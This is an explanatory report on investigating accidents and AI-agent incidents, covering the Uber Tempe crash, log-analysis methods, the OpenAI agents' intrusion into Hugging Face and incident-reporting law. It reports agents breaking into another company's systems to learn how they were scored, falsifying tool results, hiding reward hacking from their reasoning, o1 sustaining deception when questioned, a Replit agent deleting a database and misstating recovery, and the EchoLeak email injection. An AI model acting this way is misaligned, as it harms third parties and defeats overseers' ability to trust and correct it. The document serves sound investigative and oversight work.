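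| State of Arizona | Permission to test | None required for cars with an operator | Did not ask for a safety plan |
| NHTSA | Standards and guidance | Voluntary reports from developers | Did not assess the reports |

In the third step, investigators also ask why each controller's behaviour seemed reasonable at the time. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made note-taking easier, and using one operator per car let the company put more cars on the road. Uber's system switched off Volvo's braking because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Each decision removed a protection that the others depended on.

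The fourth step is to look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure. In Tempe, the software left hard braking to the operator, and management relied on her to stay alert while working alone. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures as it becomes more reliable. The design therefore gave its most urgent task to a person who was unlikely to do it reliably. Supervisors could have discovered this problem from the videos. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked.

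The last step is to recommend changes and assign someone to carry them out. Uber restored the second operator, installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The board recommended that NHTSA make developers' safety reports compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require a safety plan before allowing tests. It also recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system.

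CAST takes much longer than finding a broken part. It also gives no rule for deciding how far up the hierarchy to go or how much each weakness contributed, so two careful analysts could draw different maps of the same accident. When an analysis lists many contributors, each can blame the others, so every recommendation needs a named owner and a deadline. Even then, the work may not be finished. Uber expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the whole group to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

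## Investigating an incident caused by a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. It may run for days before anything goes wrong, whereas the investigators in Tempe had to explain about six seconds of a car's behaviour. The agent leaves a transcript of its instructions, the text the model wrote, the tool calls and the tools' outputs. Many agents also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action.

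Suppose a bank uses an agent to merge duplicate customer files. At step 412 of one night's run, the agent issues a command that merges 300 pairs of files without comparing birth dates. In many pairs, the two files belong to different people with the same name, so some customers now have a stranger's defaults on their record.

The bank can follow the same steps as after a physical accident, but reading the evidence takes far longer. A transcript of a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, contains roughly 750,000 English words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish it.

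Replay is also riskier because the agent's tool calls changed the bank's database, and repeating them on the live system would merge more files. Investigators need a copy of the database from before step 412. They could instead give the agent the recorded replies, but these no longer match once the agent sends a different query, just as recorded camera images no longer match once a simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did.

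Even a perfect copy may produce a different result. Language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list, so the same input can lead to a merge in one run and a question to staff in the next. Fixing the random seed may not be enough to reproduce the result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that behaviour can also depend on the documents the agent could search, the state of its tools and hidden routing of requests between models.

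If another agent made the list of supposed duplicates, the mistake may be in that agent's transcript. Investigators then need every transcript on one timeline and a record of which agent read which message. They can also ask the model why it merged the files, but its answer will be fluent whether or not it is true.

### Classes of cause and the records that test them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that safety investigators use for human error. They sort causes into three classes:

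- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing malicious instructions.
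- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come closest to the harm. The bank's incident could have causes in every class.

| Class | Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
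| System | The system prompt discourages leaving cases for staff | System prompt and its change log |
| System | The scaffolding dropped the birth dates before the model received the data | Inputs and outputs of each component |
| Contextual | The database tool allowed merges without approval | Tool permissions and documentation |
| Contextual | Two databases stored dates in different formats | Tool replies and a copy of the data |
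| Cognitive | The agent had both birth dates but matched on name alone | Reasoning text and the tool call |

The classes can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever one helps to find a correction. "The agent misunderstood the data" is a poor final explanation, because the bank can't work out from it what to change.

To test such hypotheses, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues argue that an incident report should identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools and include redacted logs. They say developers and operators should also keep the reasoning text, the complete logs of every component and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, in case an investigator asks for them.

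Some model providers agree not to store any of an approved customer's data. Ezell and colleagues concede that this may rule out a fuller investigation, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. Those rules wouldn't have prevented the bank's incident, which didn't involve misuse. A bank with such an agreement should therefore keep its own logs.

Ezell and colleagues' case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and obtain confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information suggested a cause in each class. The scaffolding failed to filter the email, Copilot had access to the inbox, and the model either failed to distinguish the email's commands from the user's or distinguished them and complied anyway. They could not tell which of these two errors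 the model made, because Microsoft had not published the logs or reasoning text. The difference affects the repair, since a model that confuses the two sources may need clearer labels on untrusted text, while one that recognises the commands and still complies probably needs different training.

### What each level of access can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise an investigation around how much access the investigator has. Their process model combines four phases of work with three levels of access: full, partial and query-only.

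| | Full access | Partial access | Query-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical investigator | Model's developer | Firm using another company's model | Outside regulator |
| Collection | Model, training data and all logs | Prompts, logs, tool calls and searchable documents | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Signed copies of model and data | Dated snapshots of logs, documents and settings | Transcripts and the reported version |
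| Analysis | Trace behaviour to training data; inspect the model's internals | Match logs; rerun the parts within reach | Try new inputs; build an imitation of the model |
| Reporting | Detailed causal account | Partial reconstruction with probabilities | Pattern of behaviour, with low confidence |

They apply this to the imaginary financial firm whose agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the agent's policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can demonstrate a harmful pattern but can't tell whether it comes from the model or its inputs. The developer has also updated the model since the incident, so the regulator's confidence is low.

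These grades oversimplify real cases. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models, so a developer with full access may still be wrong. But a bank with partial access could prove from its scaffolding logs that the birth dates never reached the model. Access limits which tests an investigator can run, but confidence in a finding should depend on their results.

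Investigators should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. The model's working memory may last only until the next request, and the exact text assembled for the model is usually lost unless somebody logs it. The trained model and its training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer. Whoever is harmed first therefore often can't get the evidence that would best explain the harm.

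### Searching transcripts that nobody can read in full

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure for this much text. The work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several other organisations. The steps are:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Explore them, reading some transcripts by hand.
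4. Turn the purpose into a specific question with observable signals.
5. Build a scanner, which is an automated method for finding those signals.
6. Validate the scanner against correct labels, which usually come from people.
7. Use the results to flag cases or for statistical analysis.

In one example, agents attempted 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. The scores were unexpectedly low, and researchers who read some of the transcripts suspected that the agents were refusing parts of the work. A scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few cases, because agents often refused in other words. The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. When they checked its output, they found agents that had given up after claiming that a task was unsolvable, so they widened the definition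 of indirect refusal.

The scanner chose the right category in 99 per cent of the validation cases. This is encouraging, but a single researcher supplied the labels, and refusal is easier to recognise than deception. The paper also names two models when it describes the validation, so it is unclear which one achieved this result.

A scanner that works on refusals may fail on other behaviour. Dubois and colleagues warn that model-based scanners sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. These scanners also report events that aren't in the transcript, so they should have to cite the passages they rely on. They can miss details in the middle of long transcripts and may favour text written by similar models. Switching to another model means validating the scanner again.

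The published example also drops incomplete runs from the database. That may suit an evaluation, but after an incident, a run that stopped abruptly may be the most important one.

It is also hard to find every instance of a rare behaviour. Suppose the bank's agent has issued 10,000 merge commands, of which 20 were wrong. A scanner that catches 95 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about 119 commands, including 19 of the wrong ones. Investigators can review 119 commands by hand, but the one remaining error is among some 9,880 unflagged commands, and a random check of 500 would probably not include it. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and reading what it flags. For the bank, this could mean reviewing every merge in which the birth dates differ.

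### Rerunning the step that caused the harm

Suppose the logs show that the birth dates did reach the model, and the system prompt contains the sentence "Leave no duplicates for staff to resolve." To test whether this instruction mattered, the investigators restore the copied database, load the transcript up to step 411 and let the same model version continue 50 times. They then delete the sentence and repeat the test.

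| System prompt | Runs that merge without comparing birth dates | Rate | 95 per cent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28 to 54% |
| Instruction removed | 5 of 50 | 10% | 4 to 21% |

If the instruction made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. The result would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction even if the investigators had tried removing 20 different instructions. They can reasonably conclude that, from this point in the transcript, the instruction makes the harmful merge more likely. The best estimate is an increase of 30 percentage points, with a range of about 13 to 45.

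The test also helps estimate whether the original merge depended on the instruction. If the two rates are taken at face value, then out of 100 runs, 40 would end in a harmful merge with the instruction and 10 without it. At most 10 of those 40 merges would therefore have happened anyway, so the probability that the original merge depended on the instruction is at least 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. With so few runs, that lower bound is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent.

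The investigators can't conclude that the instruction was the only cause, because 30 of the 50 runs that included it caused no harm and five runs without it did. They also can't conclude that the agent will cause harm in 40 per cent of all its work. If it reaches a situation like the one at step 411 on only one night in 100, it will cause harm on 0.4 per cent of nights.

The investigators may also have underestimated the instruction's effect. The first 411 steps came from a run that included it, and the model may have written "I must not leave any of these for staff" at step 200. Deleting the instruction from the system prompt would leave that sentence in place. To measure the whole effect, the investigators would have to run the task from the beginning with and without the instruction. They should also try replacing it with a harmless sentence of similar length, in case any change to the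 prompt would have altered the result.

Failing to reproduce a harmful act in reruns doesn't rule out the model as the cause. If the true rate is one in 1,000 runs, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of 50 reruns will reproduce the act. An operator that runs the same step 10,000 times a day would still get about ten harmful acts.

### Reasoning text and later self-report

Suppose that just before the merge, the model wrote, "Same name and same city, so these are duplicates." The model may have written this apparent explanation without relying on it.

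In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They added misleading cues to questions, for example by making option A the correct answer in every worked example. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. They reviewed 426 explanations that supported the cued answers and found only one that mentioned the cue.

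Later models trained to reason at length disclosed more of what influenced their answers but still left out a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave such models hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws deliberately placed in the program that scored them. They did so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of six test environments they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

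The absence of a factor from the reasoning text is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose the investigators initially put the probability that the instruction influenced the merge at 50 per cent. If real influences appear in the reasoning text a quarter of the time and false ones never do, finding no mention of the instruction lowers that probability only to 43 per cent.

The best argument for still reading the text is that a model has to use it as working memory for a long plan, whereas it could follow the cues in these experiments without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read only a model's actions caught 60 per cent of its cheating on coding tasks,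 while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 per cent. But as Ezell and colleagues note, the same study found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the thought.

Developers' statements in 2026 are mixed on whether reasoning text is becoming less informative. OpenAI researchers and others reported in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about how to write its reasoning only 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for its final output. This suggests that models could not easily disguise their reasoning on purpose. However, Anthropic disclosed in April that a technical error had exposed the reasoning text to the program that calculates rewards in about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The company was unsure how much this had affected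 the model's reasoning. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning of the version involved, and whether the transcript contains the raw reasoning or only a summary.

Investigators can also test whether the text mattered. In the bank's case, they could delete "Same name and same city" before step 412, or change it to "Same name, but different birth dates", and rerun the step. If the merge rate barely changes, that sentence probably had little to do with the merge.

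The model's later account of its conduct deserves less weight. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and then told him that he could not restore it, but he tried and succeeded. A model questioned afterwards can usually draw only on the transcript, and it may give a plausible account that doesn't match its internal calculation. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but the researchers found that one pathway had estimated the sum and another had worked out the last digit.

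A model may also keep up a deception when questioned. Meinke and colleagues (2024) questioned OpenAI's o1 after tests in which it had acted deceptively, and it gave deceptive answers to more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions. Asking the model is still a quick way to gather hypotheses. The bank could ask it the same neutral question in 20 separate sessions, collect every cause it proposes and test each by replay.

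### The inquiries into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when they communicated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and also invited three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

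Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their access to OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report and limited quotations from the reasoning text to 30 snippets.

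The investigators first had to find out whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' exchanges and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They found the transcripts for only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and found the transcripts for 25 per cent. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simpler search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and identified the agent that had probably written each of six more. Without this check, they might have drawn conclusions from a set that left out most of the attack.

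Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. The model searched the transcripts in 12 sweeps for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated the importance of each passage it found. Further copies followed up the results and wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators checked parts of this analysis and found serious mistakes. One copy had left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

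GPT-5.6 Sol was also poorly suited to be a neutral reader, because about 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on it. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They noticed no outright lies but doubt that they would have detected any.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. When an agent can affect its own record, investigators should compare that record with logs from systems the agent cannot affect.

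To study motive, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one label. The model labelled 97 as seeking access to, or information about, the automated program that would score their work, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scoring program appeared to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the scoring worked, not by stealing answers.

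The reasoning text helped distinguish the two motives, because a search through private data fits either one. It also showed that the agents expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. An observer who knew only how the scoring actually worked would have struggled to explain much of what the agents did.

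This text is worth taking fairly seriously because the agents were carrying out plans over many hours, which is when models most need to write their reasoning down, and Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. But the investigators had no time to check the motive labels carefully, and the two main motives were often hard to separate. They also couldn't rerun the main model with a different instruction or an altered thought. The finding is good evidence of which reasons appeared most often in the text, but weaker evidence of what caused the agents to act.

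In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the inquiry established more about contextual factors and cognitive errors than about system factors. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and the agents involved were usually working on one of these. The inquiry did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not explain why many of the runs ended at the same moment on 12 July, or rule out that agents altered records after the period examined.

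OpenAI published its own report the same day. It drew partly on the outside investigators' work, and they neither saw it beforehand nor checked its claims, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access that the NTSB has. In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators reported a pretty good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important topics but expected such inquiries to become harder.

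The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a fuller inquiry should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned corrections would address the cause. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted model and its training records, investigators could later carry out the reruns that were impossible in August.

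## Reporting incidents and giving outsiders access to the records

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chose which outsiders would investigate and what they could read. Operators often have less freedom, because several laws specify what they or their providers must report and who can demand the records. Operators should find out before an incident which of these laws apply to them, because the shortest deadlines are a day or two.

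### Triggers and deadlines

The days in this table usually run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

| Regime | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
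| EU medical-device rules | Manufacturer, to the national device authority | Death; serious deterioration in health; serious threat to public health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a public-health threat |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturer, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); hospital, to the FDA for deaths and normally to the manufacturer for injuries | Device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury; manufacturers also report some malfunctions | Manufacturer 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger is urgent; hospital 10 working days |
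| US order on automated driving | Companies named in the order, to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator | Crash with the system in use at any time in the 30 seconds before | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for many lesser ones |
| California's frontier-model law, SB 53 | Developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |

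Under the AI Act these deadlines are outer limits. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider can correct a dangerous fault quickly if it notifies the authorities first, but it should keep a runnable copy of the old version.

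As Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, an operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, and takes over the provider's reporting duty if it cannot reach the provider. The purchase contract should therefore name a provider contact who can be reached at weekends.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to interpret these rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an incident can count under the draft even if the AI system caused the harm only indirectly, and the draft's examples include a faulty medical analysis and the denial of a loan. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) says that a breach of fundamental rights counts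 only if the interference is significant and large-scale. On that reading, nobody would have to report that a single applicant was refused a loan because of a namesake's defaults. The provider probably would have to report the same fault if it affected thousands of people, mostly from an ethnic group in which a few surnames are common.

Like Article 86, Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it has little effect until the rules defining high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* includes incident reporting among the delayed duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank that keeps its present credit model unchanged may therefore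 stay outside the reporting duty. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged.

For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and manufacturers report injuries under the medical device rules. If diagnostic software misses a stroke and the patient dies, an EU manufacturer has at most 10 days to report it, while a US manufacturer usually has 30. Cars have separate rules, so a crash in Germany doesn't trigger Article 73. Robots will mostly come under the EU's machinery rules, and the EU has told the Commission to update those rules by August 2028 with requirements that reflect Article 73.

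Unlike the others, NHTSA's order doesn't require the company to decide whether its system contributed to the crash. NHTSA first issued the order in 2021, and the third amendment, in force since June 2025, extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, and lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles now need a monthly report only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A simple trigger makes omissions easier to detect, as happened when Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its report. But the reports don't include the miles driven, so nobody can use them alone to compare the safety of two companies.

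### The Hugging Face incident under two laws

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The table counts days from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because it must have known about the attack by then.

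| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What would make it reportable | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | A serious incident, which under the EU's code of practice includes a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Last day for the first report | 5 August, if the law applied | 26 July, under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The Commission's AI Office |
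| Content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Events, causes, harm and corrective action |
| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share, to the attack. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused no such harm. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. They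 find the first two conditions arguable and the third hardest to meet, so OpenAI was arguably not required to report the attack in California.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't change this. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses that the code is voluntary, although the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable under the Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. But they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

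To apply California's definition, the developer must know things that only an investigation can establish. The outside investigators who found that agents had falsified tool results published their findings on 26 August, three weeks after the last possible reporting date. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safety or security. Such a broad trigger could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, but Arnold and Llerena answer that most reports can be short and periodic, and that companies can be allowed to combine and anonymise them.

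Reports also need to describe how systems interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. They cite German fuel prices, which rose when pricing algorithms reacted to one another without explicit coordination. Each retailer could truthfully report that its algorithm had worked as designed.

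### Who needs to see what

The recipient of a report learns that something happened, but seldom gets enough information to check why. The next table lists the minimum each person or body needs to do its job.

| Role | Least it needs | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Own data, the reasons, and whether corrected data would change the result | The model and other people's files |
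| Reviewer | The full decision record, the person's evidence, a rerun on corrected data | The source code |
| Safety investigator | Complete logs, the exact software version, a way to rerun it, interviews with staff | Names of uninvolved customers |
| Regulator | Incident reports, technical documentation, error rates by slice, and power to demand more | Routine copies of every record |
| Court | Evidence about the disputed facts, and an expert who can test the model | Records irrelevant to the claim |
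| Researcher | Comparable records of many incidents, with versions, causes and amount of use | Identities |
| Public | What happened, which system was involved, how severe the harm was and what has changed | Raw logs |

Safety investigators need the widest access because nobody knows at the start which records will matter. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving them access on the developer's premises or through a special interface, which lets them run tests without taking a copy of the model.

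Companies may delete records before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. If someone realises after six weeks that an agent harmed them, the log may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or would be more serious, for example when agents help people make financial decisions.

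The AI Office can order providers it supervises directly, including those whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, to give it access to the system, provide explanations and retain data. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or operator if necessary. For products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive covers injury and property damage, but not a loss such as a refused loan. It requires national law to let courts order disclosure once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

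Researchers and the public rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. NHTSA publishes crash reports, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, the conditions the system was designed for and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA has withheld narratives at Tesla's request. Without the version and the narrative, a researcher can't tell whether an update stopped a particular kind of crash.

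### Secrets, bystanders and copied models

Trade secrecy seldom justifies refusing everyone access to a record, because a company can show it to a regulator or court without giving it to competitors. The Court of Justice took this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The new EU enforcement rules protect business secrets when a company under investigation asks to see the AI Office's file, but they don't stop the office from using information it needs to prove an infringement.

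Organisations can often explain a decision just as well without revealing other people's data. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it accepted "a 58-year-old dentist in your town with two loans". People in the town could identify the dentist from that description. The bank could instead invent a similar applicant, run the model on that applicant's data and report the result. Crash videos are harder to anonymise, because blurring a cyclist's face may remove the evidence that he had looked towards the car. Investigators should get the original video, and the public should get a blurred copy.

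Explanations can also help someone copy the model. For a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight wᵢ on input xᵢ, the Shapley share is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the average of that input in the reference group and the calculation treats the inputs as independent. Someone who gets attributions for two applicants, x and x′, who differ in every input can subtract one from the other:

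wᵢ = (φᵢ − φ′ᵢ) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Someone can therefore work out every weight from two explained decisions, however many inputs the model has. With only the exact scores, they would need 21 queries for a model with 20 inputs.

More complicated models take longer to copy, but not always much longer. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied a commercially hosted decision tree, trained on German credit data, with 1,150 queries in less than 11 minutes. The service returned a confidence value with each answer, and the researchers used these values to tell the tree's branches apart. An explanation that named the branch would have made the tree even easier to copy.

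The risk grows with the number of queries, so it is a poor reason to refuse an applicant who wants five. It would take 230 such applicants, pooling their answers, to reach 1,150 queries. Each query reveals more about a simple weighted score, so for such a model the bank could show the effect of each correction without giving exact attributions. For researchers, who may need thousands of queries, a supervised environment is safer than an open interface.

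Someone might also use explanations to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. If the data covered only people who had defaulted on loans, this would reveal that the person had defaulted. Shokri and colleagues found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that explanations based on gradients leaked membership information on some datasets, while methods that vary the input and observe the output leaked much less. Explanations that show real training cases directly reveal that those cases were in the data.

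Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers, and in many countries also material prepared for litigation. This encourages companies to have their lawyers run incident investigations, but it doesn't make existing logs privileged. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. An operator should keep its factual timeline separate from its lawyers' advice, so that it can give investigators the timeline without arguing over the advice.

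### Learning from accidents without assigning blame

The hardest conflict is over what people tell investigators. Under the international rules for civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The rules restrict the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other uses, unless the competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm to future investigations. A pilot who expects the police to read her statement may call a lawyer and say nothing, so other crews can't learn from her mistake.

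There is some evidence that people are more willing to report errors when they are protected. US pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports, which indicates that people will use such a system, but the total doesn't show how often they leave out the worst details.

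Victims and courts have strong reasons to want the same evidence. A family may need it to win compensation, and a company may have less reason to change if it knows nobody can use its admissions against it. Lawsuits also uncover evidence, as when the victims' expert in the Miami trial recovered the crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. A finding can still place blame without using the word. For example, the NTSB named the Uber operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash.

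Courts can release some of an accident investigation's records and withhold others. In 2015 a jet crashed at an air show in Shoreham, England, and killed 11 people. When the police asked for the accident investigators' material, the High Court released film shot during the flight but withheld the pilot's statements to the investigators.

The same division works well for machine-learning systems. Testimony needs protection because fear of punishment can silence an engineer. That argument doesn't extend to logs, since fear can't change what a sensor has already recorded. However, the company decides beforehand what to log, and may log less if courts can obtain every record. Mandatory logging limits this problem if the required fields are detailed enough.

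The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates safety investigations from the pursuit of wrongdoing, which it leaves to police and regulators. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents with automated vehicles to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, while the company responsible for the system faces fines or the loss of its authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured.

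Compensation is handled separately. Under a UK act of 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then claim against whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove what was wrong with the software, which removes one of the main reasons for demanding engineers' statements, though families who want someone held responsible will still want those statements. The government aims to have the full regime working in the second half of 2027, so no one yet knows how often inspectors and police will compete for the same evidence.

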